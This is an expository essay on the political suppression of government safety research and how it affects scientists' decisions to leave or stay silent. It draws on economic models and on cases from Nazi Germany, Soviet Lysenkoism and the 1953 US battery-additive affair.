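# Political Subordination of Safety Research and the Retention of Scientists

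## What political subordination means and why it might drive researchers away

Governments employ or fund many of the people who research safety questions, such as whether a drug damages the heart, how much lead a child can safely swallow, or whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work. Politicians usually accept findings they dislike, but they occasionally suppress the report, rewrite its summary, cut the funding or retaliate against those responsible. In 1953, for example, the US Commerce Secretary tried to remove the head of the National Bureau of Standards after its staff found a battery additive useless.

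This kind of conduct is the political subordination of safety research. Its immediate effect is that people keep using something harmful. It may also do slower damage if scientists who expect interference leave government or never apply. Evidence on whether this happens, and to which scientists, comes from cases ranging from Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1930s to the US government's AI testing institute in 2026. Economists and political scientists have given good reasons to expect an effect, but their reasoning also implies that the number of people who leave will be a poor measure of its size.

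### Subordination and what resembles it

Safety research measures whether a product, substance, technology or practice causes harm, and how much. Examples include crash tests, drug trials, studies of factory workers' lungs, and tests of whether an AI model can help someone break into a computer network. Campaigning for a ban is not safety research, even when a scientist does it.

Political subordination means suppressing, altering, defunding or punishing safety research because its findings are politically unwelcome. The definition depends on motive, and a rough test of motive is whether the official would have done the same if the study had found the opposite. If a minister shelves a pesticide study that found harm but would have published it if it had found none, the minister has subordinated it.

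An official can subordinate safety research to politics by withholding a finished report or altering it, for example by deleting a table, softening a conclusion, or adding doubts that the scientists do not share. Officials can also dismiss a researcher, or end funding for a line of research to prevent unwelcome findings. They can move an office to a distant city, knowing that many staff will resign rather than move their families. They can also bar scientists from publishing, or from speaking to journalists without clearance. The methods other than dismissal matter because dismissing a scientist has often been difficult. According to Kellogg Insight, in *Civil Servants Often Work for Administrations They Disagree with Politically*, the design of the US career civil service protects its members from politically motivated firing. An official who wants a protected scientist to leave therefore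 has a reason to make the job unpleasant instead.

Policy override resembles political subordination, but the official accepts the finding as stated and decides against its apparent implication for other reasons. Suppose a minister announces that a solvent causes about forty cancers a year and that she will not ban it, because a ban would close too many factories. The research measures the harm, but she still has to decide how much harm to accept. Her decision may be wrong, even callous, but she has left the research alone, and anyone can use it to argue against her.

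Ordinary budget cuts also fall outside the definition. A legislature that trims every agency by 5% will end some safety studies without anybody having looked at their results. Purges based on identity are excluded too, because the government removes scientists for their religion, ancestry or nationality, whatever they have found. Such purges are useful evidence of what happens to a field when its people leave, but not of how scientists respond to interference with findings. Real cases are often mixed. A government can hide a targeted cut inside a general one, and an official who means to override a finding may be tempted to slant the summary first to make the decision look better.

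### Leaving, objecting and keeping quiet

The standard vocabulary for how people respond to a deteriorating organisation comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which distinguishes two responses. Exit is leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns. Voice is staying and complaining in the hope that the organisation will improve. Loyalty is an attachment that affects the choice between them. It keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives their complaints time to work.

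Exit and voice interfere with each other. Hirschman observed that voice suffers badly when the most quality-conscious customers, or the most valuable members, are the ones who leave. In a laboratory, the toxicologist most offended by a doctored report is probably also the one who would have objected most forcefully, so if she resigns, the agency loses her objections as well as her expertise.

Hirschman was also struck by how seldom American officials resign in protest, in a country that otherwise approves of leaving. The preface to *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* lists among its puzzles the "unhappy" top officials who failed to resign over Vietnam. He had at first assumed that, loyalty aside, exit required almost no sacrifice, while voice took time and effort. The protests that followed the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 later led him to qualify this view. Exit does require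 sacrifice from a government scientist, who may give up a pension, a long-running data set and a laboratory that no other employer has.

When people stand to lose a lot by either leaving or objecting, many will stay and say nothing. This silence is not one of Hirschman's two responses, but it may be the most important outcome for safety research, and staff counts will not reveal it. It often takes the form of self-censorship, in which researchers avoid topics, words or conclusions because they expect punishment, even though nobody has ordered them to. The public administration scholar Don Moynihan, reviewing the evidence, concludes that politicization discourages people from sharing accurate but unwelcome information. He adds, in *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, that officials who are easy to remove have less reason to keep up their skills. An agency could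 therefore keep all its scientists and still lose much of the accurate information and expertise it employs them to provide.

### What scientists pay for freedom

Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the pay a worker gives up to get a valued feature of a job, such as the freedom to publish. The obvious way to measure how much scientists value that freedom is to compare the salaries of those who are allowed to publish with the salaries of those who are not.

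That comparison is misleading because abler scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose two biologists are each choosing between a firm that forbids publication and one that allows it. The stronger biologist is offered 100,000 by the first firm and 83,000 by the second, while the weaker is offered 70,000 and 58,000. If the stronger chooses the freedom to publish and the weaker chooses the higher salary, an economist who sees only the jobs they hold will record 83,000 with publishing and 70,000 without, and will conclude that freedom comes with higher pay. But the job that allowed publishing offered each biologist about 17% less.

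The economist Scott Stern avoided the problem by collecting the offers that people turned down as well as those they took. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), he surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre and looking for long-term work. Sixty-six of them had received more than one final offer, for a total of 164 offers, according to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015). For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether the newcomer could continue postdoctoral projects. He also combined the last three into an index of how far the employer was oriented to science.

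A little algebra, adapted from the wage equation in Williams's notes, makes the advantage of this design clear. Write the salary in an offer as

w = γ × [β + (φb − a) × S]

where γ is the researcher's ability, β is what a unit of ability is worth to any employer, and S is 1 for a science-oriented employer and 0 for others. The letter b stands for the extra productivity that an employer gains from taking part in open science, φ for the share of that gain which the researcher can bargain for, and a for the researcher's taste for science. In logarithms, ability becomes a separate term, ln γ, which is the same in every offer to the same person. Subtract one of her offers from another and it vanishes. What remains depends on φb − a, and its sign could go either way: researchers may accept less because they enjoy science, or get more because science makes them productive.

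Stern found that researchers' taste for science affects their pay more than the productivity gain does. When he compared offers across all recipients, science-oriented jobs paid slightly more, but the difference could easily have been chance. When he compared offers to the same person, they paid clearly less. Williams highlights an estimate of −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, which she gives as a discount of about 20% (the exact conversion is nearer 17%). The pattern held when Stern excluded academic jobs, so low university pay alone does not explain it. Under the model's assumptions, the figure underestimates the taste for science, because any share of the productivity gain that researchers capture offsets part of the discount.

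Stern's study covers only 66 people, all from one discipline and strong institutions, and all near the start of their careers. Stern checked two of the obvious worries and found that candidates with one offer had been offered similar jobs to those with several, and that rejected offers resembled accepted ones. But a firm that allows publishing may also have better colleagues or shorter hours, and comparing offers made to the same person controls only for differences between people. Williams adds that young scientists may want to publish because a list of papers helps them get the next job, in which case the "taste" for publishing is partly an investment. Either way, they lose something when an employer stops them publishing, though a scientist five years from retirement would lose much less of the career benefit.

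Averages also hide large differences among scientists. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates about trading publication for pay. They reported that some were unwilling to give up publishing, while others would not accept lower pay to keep it. An earlier version of the study, with 1,400 life scientists, also found large differences in how much salary individuals would trade for being able to publish in a company job. These differences affect where scientists work. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that students who prefer industry care more about salary and have a weaker taste for science than those who prefer universities. Together, these studies establish that many researchers treat freedom as part of their compensation and that they differ widely in how much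 they value it, but none observed scientists whose terms changed after they joined.

### Expertise that nobody uses

Some officials care less about publishing than about what the government does with their knowledge. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), the political scientists Gailmard and Patty built a formal model of such officials. They started by asking why anyone would spend years mastering an agency's subject, records and procedures when much of that knowledge is worth little anywhere else.

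Their model has a legislature and an official, and it runs for two periods. The official is either a "zealot", meaning anyone who cares about the results of policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay. The legislature cannot tell which it has hired. It first decides how much discretion to allow, meaning how far the official may move policy from the legislature's default. The official then chooses whether to become an expert, at a cost c. Only an expert learns a fact about the world that affects how policy will work, such as how poisonous a solvent is. The official sets policy within the permitted range and decides whether to stay for the second period, although jobs outside pay more. Finally, the legislature sets the discretion for the second period, knowing whether the official is an expert.

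Slackers are easy to predict. Expertise brings them nothing and outside jobs pay better, so they never invest and always leave. The legislature gives no discretion to someone it knows to be uninformed, because its own guess is as good as theirs. Zealots are the interesting case. Gailmard and Patty assume that expertise costs too much to be worth acquiring for one period and little enough to be worth acquiring for two. A zealot therefore invests only if she expects to keep the job and to have a say in it. Once she is an expert, she will stay if

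policy gain from staying > (w − r) + z × c

where w is the outside wage, r the government wage and z the proportion of zealots among potential officials. The gain on the left compares policy made by her, with an expert's discretion, to policy made by an uninformed newcomer with a newcomer's discretion. The term z × c is there because she can free-ride: the likelier it is that her successor will also care and learn the job, the less she loses by going. In the authors' words, "discretion is a substitute for money, but only for zealots".

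The model has two possible outcomes. In "politicized competence", the legislature gives experts real discretion, and only zealots learn the job and stay. In a "regime of clerkship", the legislature gives officials no discretion, so nobody learns anything and everybody leaves after one period. The model has no equilibrium with neutral experts who serve any master, the ideal of civil service reformers. Secure tenure encourages expertise, because the more likely an official is to keep her job, the more effort she will put into becoming good at it.

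Suppression, in these terms, takes away discretion after the expert has worked to acquire her expertise. Some experts will then leave for better wages elsewhere. Newcomers who have seen this happen will not develop the expertise in the first place, and records of departures will not show that loss. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) describe the underlying problem as contractual, because politicians cannot bind themselves not to meddle. In their model, suitable wages and promotion standards can partly make up for this, but the right ones differ greatly depending on whether the agency's expertise is also marketable in the private sector. A toxicologist's skills are at least partly marketable there, but Gailmard and Patty's argument requires only that some of the expertise be specific to the job.

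Applying the model to scientists raises two difficulties. First, the model's experts use discretion to pull policy towards their own preferences, and the legislature accepts this in exchange for their knowledge. Where the facts are fairly certain, or officials want something very different from what legislators want, the legislature may do better with clerks, so a politician could cite Gailmard and Patty in favour of tighter political control. Second, a zealot whose accurate findings the minister publishes but overrides, year after year, has about as little reason to stay as one whose findings the minister hides. The distinction between override and subordination matters for the integrity of research, but it may predict resignations only among scientists who, like many of Stern's biologists, value publication itself.

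Surveys of US federal executives fit the model's predictions. The political scientist Mark Richardson found that executives who see their agency as politicized are more likely to leave and do less to build expertise. Bertelli and Lewis (2013), in *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, found that more executives intended to leave where senior executives had little influence over policy. Executives with agency-specific skills were less likely to intend to leave, and outside options made them more likely to, unless they had invested heavily in such skills. Few of these executives run experiments, so the findings may not apply to researchers. Richardson also found that people whose views differ from those of the political appointees are more likely to perceive politicization, so some of the departures may come from disagreement with the appointees.

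### An invented example

Suppose a government research job pays 150,000 a year (all figures here are made up). Researcher A values the freedom to report her findings at 60,000 and has an outside offer of 200,000. Researcher B values it at 10,000 and has an outside offer of 155,000. Each outside figure includes the value of whatever freedom that job allows. To each researcher, the government job is worth its salary plus the value they place on the freedom to report, multiplied by the chance of keeping that freedom.

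| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the job with no suppression | 210,000 | 160,000 |
| Outside offer | 200,000 | 155,000 |
| Worth with a 30% chance of suppression | 192,000 | 157,000 |
| Decision | leaves | stays |

At first, both stay. A 30% chance of suppression reduces A's 60,000 to 42,000, so she leaves. B loses only 3,000 and stays. A would leave once the chance of suppression passed about 17%, and B once it passed 50%. The government could keep A by raising her pay by a little over 8,000, but the pay gap for AI researchers is often far too wide for small raises to help.

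If the agency replaces A with somebody like B, it has as many researchers as before, but the average value they put on freedom falls from 35,000 to 10,000. This is a selection effect, a change in which researchers stay or apply rather than how many. B need not be a worse scientist than A, but he is less likely to object, so a politician who wants to suppress the next report will meet less resistance than the first time.

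A pay cut has the opposite effect on who leaves. If the salary falls by 6,000 and freedom is unchanged, the job is worth 204,000 to A, who stays, and 154,000 to B, who leaves. Even before the cut, B had less reason to stay than A. Who leaves can therefore be a better clue to the cause than how many leave.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

If a pay cut and a risk of suppression occur together, a researcher who would leave over pay and one who would leave over suppression will both resign, and an observer cannot tell which cause led to which resignation. This problem is common in real agencies because a government that interferes with research may also freeze salaries, cut grants, tighten visas and lay off staff in the same year. Funding is especially hard to interpret because it can be a means of subordination or unrelated to it.

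The timing of departures does not establish their cause either. Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker matched executives' survey answers to their personnel records in *Executive Control and Turnover in the Senior Executive Service*. They point out that a new president may target particular people, but that others foresee a conflict and leave before the president takes office. A departure can therefore come before the conflict that prompted it. A better approach is to compare researchers under the same employer and pay scale, some on politically contested subjects and some not, before and after the interference began. If departures rise equally in both groups, pay or generally low morale is the likelier explanation. Even this comparison fails when layoffs also fall on the contested subjects.

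The size of the loss also depends on what is counted. Separations include everyone who leaves, whether they resign, retire on schedule or are dismissed. Net loss is separations minus new hires. If 150 researchers leave an agency of 1,000 and 90 join, it has 150 separations and a net loss of 60, so people who quote one figure to dispute the other are comparing different things. Neither figure shows why people left, or whether the 90 newcomers know less or object less to political control than the 150 who left.

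Surveys of stated intentions can include questions about motives and can detect discontent before anyone leaves. But saying they may leave doesn't commit staff to anything, and many who say it are still in their jobs years later. Angry staff may also be more likely to answer the survey.

Publication affiliations, the employers that scientists list on their papers, let a researcher follow individuals for decades and across borders. They are the best of these sources for studying brain drain, a lasting net outflow of skilled people from an employer, a field or a country. Researchers have to specify which, because a chemist who moves from a federal laboratory to a nearby university is a loss to the laboratory but not to the field or the country. Affiliations lag behind events because papers take years to appear. A worse problem for this subject is that a scientist whose agency forbids her to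 publish drops out of the record exactly as if she had left.

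## Dismissed scholars in Germany and forbidden genetics in the Soviet Union, 1933–1965

Economists have measured the harm from losing scientists most thoroughly for Nazi Germany, which dismissed about 15% of its university researchers within two years. The Soviet suppression of genetics from 1948 is a much closer case of political subordination, but the data are far poorer. Unlike German scholars in the 1930s, Soviet geneticists could not emigrate, so comparing the two cases also gives some idea of what happens when scientists cannot leave.

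### The German civil service law

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after the Nazis took power, the German government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. It forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent" into retirement, a category that included anyone with a Jewish grandparent. It also let the government dismiss those whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty, and a further decree expelled all members of the Communist Party. Most professors were civil servants, and other ordinances extended the law to university staff who were not. The law exempted non-Aryans who had been in post since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it.

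An early count found 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934 among 7,266 university researchers. The economist Fabian Waldinger later traced individual scientists through university calendars and lists compiled by refugee organisations. His *Peer Effects in Science* (2009) put the share dismissed in those two years at 13.6% of physicists, 13.1% of chemists and 18.3% of mathematicians. Jews were about 0.7% of the German population.

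Germany dismissed these scholars for their ancestry or politics, not their findings. Historians cited by Waldinger estimate that about 87% of the dismissed chemists and about 79% of the dismissed mathematicians were Jewish or of Jewish descent. Different findings would not have saved the scholars' jobs, so the German evidence shows the harm done by losing scientists, not how scientists respond to interference in their research.

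A few scholars resigned before they had to, including the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber, who both qualified for exemption from dismissal. Franck resigned with a public protest. Waldinger treats such resignations as early dismissals because the Reich citizenship laws of 1935 abolished the exemptions, and nearly all of these scholars would have lost their posts then.

### Students, colleagues and buildings

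German mathematics lost far more than the number of dismissals suggests. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) reports that the dismissed mathematicians were younger than those who stayed, 43 on average against 50. They were 18% of the mathematics professors but had produced 31% of the professors' articles in leading journals between 1925 and 1932, and 47% when Waldinger weighted the articles by later citations. Göttingen, one of the two leading departments, lost ten of its 17 mathematicians. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics at Göttingen was doing without Jewish influence, Hilbert is supposed to have replied, "There is really none any more."

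Waldinger studied how the dismissals affected doctoral students. He compared how students' careers changed at departments that lost professors with how they changed over the same years at departments that lost none. Strong departments attract strong students who might have done well anywhere, so comparing strong and weak departments would not have shown the effect of the department itself. The dismissals changed the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to their students, which avoids this problem. The comparison also removes the effects of policies that affected every university alike. It works only if the two groups were following similar trends before 1933, which he checked.

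He rated each professor by citations to their articles from 1925 to 1932, and each department by the average of its professors. Aachen's technical university lost three of its seven mathematicians, but its average rose because the three had been cited less than their colleagues. Göttingen's average fell by more than half. Vacancies mostly stayed open for years because the states had pensioned off the chaired professors and did not want to pay both a pension and a salary for the same chair.

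The sample was all 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938 and for whom Waldinger had the necessary records. For a student, a department one standard deviation better meant

- a 13-point higher chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal, which 24% of all students did
- a 10-point higher chance of becoming a full professor, against an average of 19%
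- 6.3 more lifetime citations, against an average of 11.

Waldinger presents these estimates as the benefits of better teachers, but they are driven by the dismissals, so they can equally be read as the harm from losing such teachers. The results held when he excluded Jewish students, so the departure of those students does not explain the damage. Students could not simply continue with their old supervisors, because most of the dismissed professors emigrated immediately and the few who remained in Germany could no longer use university resources.

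Established colleagues fared much better. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all the German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no sign that scientists published less after losing colleagues from their own department, even very distinguished ones. Losing a coauthor did reduce output. In his 2009 draft, he estimated that losing one of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the pair had published together within the previous four years. Mathematicians coauthored too rarely for him to test the effect on them.

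One likely reason for the lack of a local effect is that colleagues at the same university seldom worked together. Only about 4% of the physicists' papers had a coauthor on the staff of the same university. A modern drug trial or reactor experiment depends on a team in one place, so a team that lost a fifth of its members might not be able to carry on as German mathematicians did.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of the dismissals with those of wartime bombing, which destroyed university buildings. Losing 10% of its staff lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the fall persisted in the long run, whereas losing 10% of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. A department's output can fall permanently even if the remaining scholars are as productive as before, because it loses the papers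 that the dismissed scholars and their future students would have written there.

The comparison probably makes equipment look more replaceable than it is. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions, which found that scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a large and lasting fall in output. An instrument that took ten years to perfect is harder to replace than a lecture hall, and a bombing survey that counts damaged buildings will not distinguish well between the two.

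### What the United States gained

The largest group of dismissed scientists ended up in the United States, often after a temporary post in another European country. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, studied the émigrés' influence in chemistry, where inventions are usually patented. They compared patenting by US inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patenting by US inventors in the fields of other German chemists. They chose this comparison because Germany had led the world in chemistry, and American firms might have been moving into German specialities anyway.

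Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Chemists in fields where American demand was already growing may have been more likely to find jobs in the United States, so the growth could have attracted the émigrés rather than resulted from their arrival. To address this, Moser and colleagues also predicted the émigrés' fields from the pre-1933 fields of all the dismissed chemists, whom the Nazis had not selected for their prospects in America. They still found an increase. According to the NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), patenting in these fields stayed high into the 1950s.

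The émigrés increased invention mainly by drawing new people into their fields, and did little for the productivity of inventors already there. Waldinger found a similar pattern in Germany, where the dismissals harmed students but not most established colleagues. On both sides of the Atlantic, senior scientists mattered most to people who had not yet chosen or learned a subject.

The 31% is a difference between fields of chemistry, though, and some of the newcomers may have left other fields that then grew more slowly. It also doesn't cover physics, where the émigrés' work was often secret and seldom patented. Waldinger notes that careful quantitative studies find the dismissals played only a mild role in moving scientific leadership from Germany to the United States, although popular histories often credit them with that shift.

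### Lysenko against the geneticists

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from Ukraine, became famous in 1929 for vernalization, the practice of moistening and chilling winter wheat seed so that it yields grain when sown in spring. The effect is real, and others had described it before him. Lysenko then claimed that the treatment would raise harvests across the Soviet Union, based largely on questionnaires that collective farms had filled in. He also claimed that the change could become hereditary, so that breeders could turn winter wheat into spring wheat by raising it in suitable conditions. By the late 1940s he was saying that wheat could produce rye.

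Lysenko held that heredity belonged to the whole organism, which absorbed its conditions of life and passed them on. He rejected the idea of a separate hereditary substance. According to Mendelian genetics, parents pass on discrete units, the genes, which sit on the chromosomes. Cold can change how a wheat plant develops, but it does not change the plant's genes to match, so the seed of a chilled plant needs chilling again. Breeders therefore have to cross plants and select among the offspring for many seasons. Soviet breeders expected a new variety of wheat to take ten years or more, but Lysenko promised one in less than three, which was impossible if the geneticists were right.

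Most genetics was not safety research, and the closest example here was a set of field trials. In 1936 the plant breeder Petr Konstantinov and two colleagues published results from several years of tests at state stations, showing that vernalization had on average hardly raised wheat yields. Lysenko responded by warning that people who insisted on such data would be swept away along with it. The Soviet leadership had just forced the peasants onto collective farms and badly needed good news about grain. It promoted him, and in 1938 he became president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences.

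Geneticists kept objecting, at growing risk. Nikolai Vavilov, a plant geneticist who had led the academy until 1935, openly opposed Lysenko by the end of the decade. The secret police arrested him in August 1940, and he died in prison in January 1943. After the war the geneticists regained some influence, and in the spring of 1948 a senior party official, Yuri Zhdanov, criticised Lysenko in a lecture. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who took his side.

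The agricultural academy met from 31 July to 7 August 1948. The government had just appointed new members, mostly Lysenko's supporters, without the usual election. Stalin had edited Lysenko's opening report, which divided biology into a progressive Soviet school, named after the fruit breeder Ivan Michurin, and a reactionary foreign one descended from Mendel. A handful of speakers defended genetics. On the last day Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Defending genetics now meant defying the party, and three of those who had defended it recanted before the session closed. The academy then adopted a resolution endorsing Lysenko's biology as the only acceptable kind.

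Within weeks the minister of higher education dismissed professors by name, removed genetics from university courses and withdrew the textbooks. The Academy of Sciences, a separate and more prestigious body, closed its main cytogenetics laboratory. Staff destroyed stocks of fruit flies that geneticists had spent years breeding. The usual estimate is that about 3,000 biologists lost their posts or went to prison. This figure is rough because it mixes dismissals with arrests, it is not always clear which years it covers, and many biologists lost a laboratory or a lecture course but kept some salary.

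### Geneticists under other names

Hardly any of these people could leave the country. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who had moved to the Soviet Union in 1933 to work with Vavilov, was able to leave in 1937 when the political climate worsened. His Soviet colleagues had to find other work.

Nikolai Dubinin, who had run the closed cytogenetics laboratory, went to a forestry institute and studied birds. Iosif Rapoport had defended genetics at the August session and refused to recant afterwards. He lost his party membership and spent years working for geological surveys. Sos Alikhanyan, one of the three who did recant, bred more productive strains of antibiotic-making moulds by exposing them to radiation and selecting useful mutants. This was still genetics, though it wasn't called that. The medical geneticist Vladimir Efroimson went to a labour camp.

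Geneticists found the best shelter in physics and chemistry institutes. Nuclear scientists had money, secrecy and Stalin's protection, and Lysenko had no authority over their institutes. They also needed geneticists, because radiation causes mutations and they had to find out how dangerous it was. Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky had spent two decades in Berlin and was serving a sentence for failing to return when he began working on the biological effects of radiation at a secret laboratory in the Urals in 1947. This work was very like safety research, and he did it for the same government that forbade genetics in its universities.

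More places opened to geneticists after Stalin's death in 1953. The chemist Nikolai Semenov took Rapoport into his Institute of Chemical Physics in 1957, where Rapoport resumed his research on chemicals that cause mutations. Igor Kurchatov, who had directed the atomic bomb project, set up a radiobiology department at his own institute in 1958, and Alikhanyan ran a genetics laboratory there. In 1959 the biochemist Vladimir Engelhardt founded an institute whose name mentioned radiation and physico-chemical biology but avoided the word "genetics". Dubinin became the first director of an openly named Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk in 1957. Nikita Khrushchev, who admired Lysenko, objected to him, and Dubinin lost the post by about 1960.

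It was much easier to hide a geneticist in a laboratory than to hide a genetics course at a university. Students who entered biology after August 1948 learned Lysenko's doctrine from teachers who owed their posts to it. To learn about genes, they had to find old books or someone willing to talk. The mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov held genetics seminars at his Moscow flat, and Timofeev-Ressovsky taught young visitors at a field station in the Urals in the late 1950s. Leningrad University was an early exception. In 1957 it restored Mikhail Lobashev, whom the ministry had dismissed in 1948, to its chair of genetics, and he published a proper genetics textbook in 1963.

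Nearly 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko in 1955, and prominent physicists wrote in support. He gave up the presidency of the agricultural academy the next year, but Khrushchev favoured him, so he stayed powerful and regained the post for a time in the early 1960s. In June 1964 Engelhardt and the physicists Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov persuaded the Academy of Sciences to refuse membership to one of Lysenko's closest allies. Khrushchev fell from power that October, and early in 1965 Lysenko lost the directorship of the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Genetics, which he had held since 1940. Schools and universities now needed people to teach genetics, which most of these institutions had not taught for 16 years. Many of the people available had trained before the war.

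### How much of the damage was Lysenko's

Lysenko's critics within Soviet biology tended to blame him and his followers. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist whose *The Rise and Fall of T. D. Lysenko* (1969) first circulated in secret, stressed their denunciations of rivals and the ruined careers that followed. Historians less close to the events have often placed more emphasis on the system around him. In *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), David Joravsky traced Lysenko's rise to the crisis of collective farming and to political bosses who wanted quick results from specialists. He also noted that the terror of the 1930s struck Lysenko's supporters as well as his opponents, which makes it hard to interpret every geneticist's arrest as punishment for genetics. In *Stalinist Science* (1997), Nikolai Krementsov presented the 1948 session as one product of a system in which the party controlled posts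 and rival groups of scientists competed for its backing. He argued that the onset of the Cold War turned the geneticists' foreign contacts, until recently an asset, into a liability.

The harm to farming is also disputed. The biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin argued in *The Problem of Lysenkoism* (1976) that Soviet yields did not show the collapse many people attributed to Lysenko. Weather, investment and collectivisation also affected harvests, so yields are a poor measure of how much the loss of genetics harmed farming.

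A comparison with physics can roughly separate the effects of Lysenkoism from those of the wider repression. The police also arrested many physicists in the late 1930s and shot some of them. Ideologues attacked relativity and quantum mechanics in the 1940s and prepared a 1949 conference that might have led to physicists being treated as geneticists had been, but the authorities called it off. Soviet physicists kept recruiting and teaching throughout, and the leading ones soon won Nobel prizes. General terror can therefore explain the deaths of many geneticists, and perhaps the fear that made others recant, but it does not explain well the missing generation of students, which resulted from the ban on genetics. The comparison is imperfect because Stalin protected physicists, whom he needed to build the bomb.

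### Open and closed borders

The scientists Germany expelled mostly left for good, and their skills contributed to American patents. A chemist who left for New York in 1934 probably had a career and students there by 1950, and a change of government in Berlin was unlikely to bring him back. Soviet geneticists, by contrast, stayed in their country but stopped working in their field. No foreign laboratory benefited, and trained people remained who could rebuild the subject once the politics changed, though they were older by then and had done little genetics for years.

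The two purges also look different in staff records. German mathematics departments shrank because vacancies stayed open. In Soviet biology departments, the selection effect took an extreme form because the state chose the replacements. It filled vacancies with people who accepted Lysenko's doctrine, so the number of biologists could have held steady while expertise in heredity disappeared.

Most of these scientists left because they were dismissed, so the Soviet case, like the German one, doesn't measure voluntary exit. It is better evidence about whether scientists stay silent. Unable to emigrate, some geneticists recanted, others changed subject or worked under a different label, and a few kept objecting and suffered severely for it. US government scientists who left in 2025 could look for work at universities, in companies or abroad, whereas the Soviet geneticists who revived their field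 in the 1950s depended on a few employers inside the country whom Lysenko could not control.

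## Battery tests and reactor safety in the United States, 1953–1977

Unlike Soviet geneticists earlier, American government scientists in the 1950s had other employers who wanted them. In 1953 staff at one federal laboratory threatened to leave over the treatment of their director, and he kept his job. Nuclear safety researchers who faced interference around 1970 had less success. Several lost staff, funding or responsibilities, and others resigned, mostly one at a time.

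### A powder for worn-out batteries

The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST, which houses the government's AI testing institute) maintained the country's units of measurement and did a little product testing for other agencies. In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, began selling a powder called AD-X2 that he said revived worn-out car batteries. These batteries often fail because hard crystals of lead sulfate build up on their plates and stop them from taking a charge. The historian Martin (2025) notes that the Bureau had been testing supposed cures since the early 1920s and thought them worthless. AD-X2 was mostly Epsom salts and Glauber's salt, which earlier sellers had also used.

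Ritchie insisted that his mixture was different, and his distributors got 28 senators to write to the Bureau. Its director, the physicist Allen Astin, tried to settle the argument in 1952 with a test based on Ritchie's procedure. According to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's official history, half the batteries got the powder and only Astin knew which ones had. A panel that included Ritchie's people inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. The Bureau concluded that the powder did nothing. Ritchie replied that the staff had not followed his procedure, especially on when to replace acid with water.

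His customers were probably sincere. The instructions also called for cleaning the battery posts, topping up the fluid and charging the battery slowly, and the Bureau's scientists thought these steps alone could revive a battery. A garage owner who treated every battery had no untreated ones for comparison. The Bureau was testing whether a product worked rather than whether it was dangerous, so the case is a borderline example of safety research.

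On 24 February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail to the senders marked "Fraudulent". Sinclair Weeks had just become Commerce Secretary, with authority over the Bureau. He had promised to help business, and a company of which he had been a director used AD-X2 and liked it. Within days the Post Office suspended its order at Weeks's request. His assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, then stopped the Bureau from giving the public information on battery additives. A Commerce official told the Bureau's head of publications to burn every copy of its circular on the additives. They agreed to lock the copies away instead, and the head of the photographic laboratory photographed the underlying data to preserve it. On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation.

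Weeks told a Senate committee that the Bureau had not been objective enough because its staff "discount entirely the play of the market place". His better argument was that a firm could lose its advertising and its mail after an adverse finding from the Bureau, and few small firms could afford to fight that. The Bureau had weakened its position by letting a business association tell the public that AD-X2 had failed, despite its usual policy of not naming products. The director served at the president's pleasure, so a new administration could legally replace him, though none had before. But these were reasons to change how the Bureau published its results, and Weeks would not have objected to Astin if the tests had favoured AD-X2.

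### Why Weeks backed down

The news broke on 31 March in a column that some 300 newspapers carried. Dozens of scientific organisations censured Weeks, according to Martin's *Acid Test*. The American Physical Society warned that the affair would damage the morale of government scientists and make it harder to recruit others. The society offered no figures, but its warning was an early public statement of the concern that political interference drives researchers away.

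The Bureau's official history states that as many as 400 staff threatened to quit, including some of the best, who had plenty of offers elsewhere. It gives no source for the number. Schooley, in *Allen V. Astin*, says nearly 400 but names the official history as his main source. Martin writes only of "scores". The figure therefore rests on one unsourced sentence that the Bureau's historian wrote decades later. The threats are better documented, since *Time* mentioned them in 1953.

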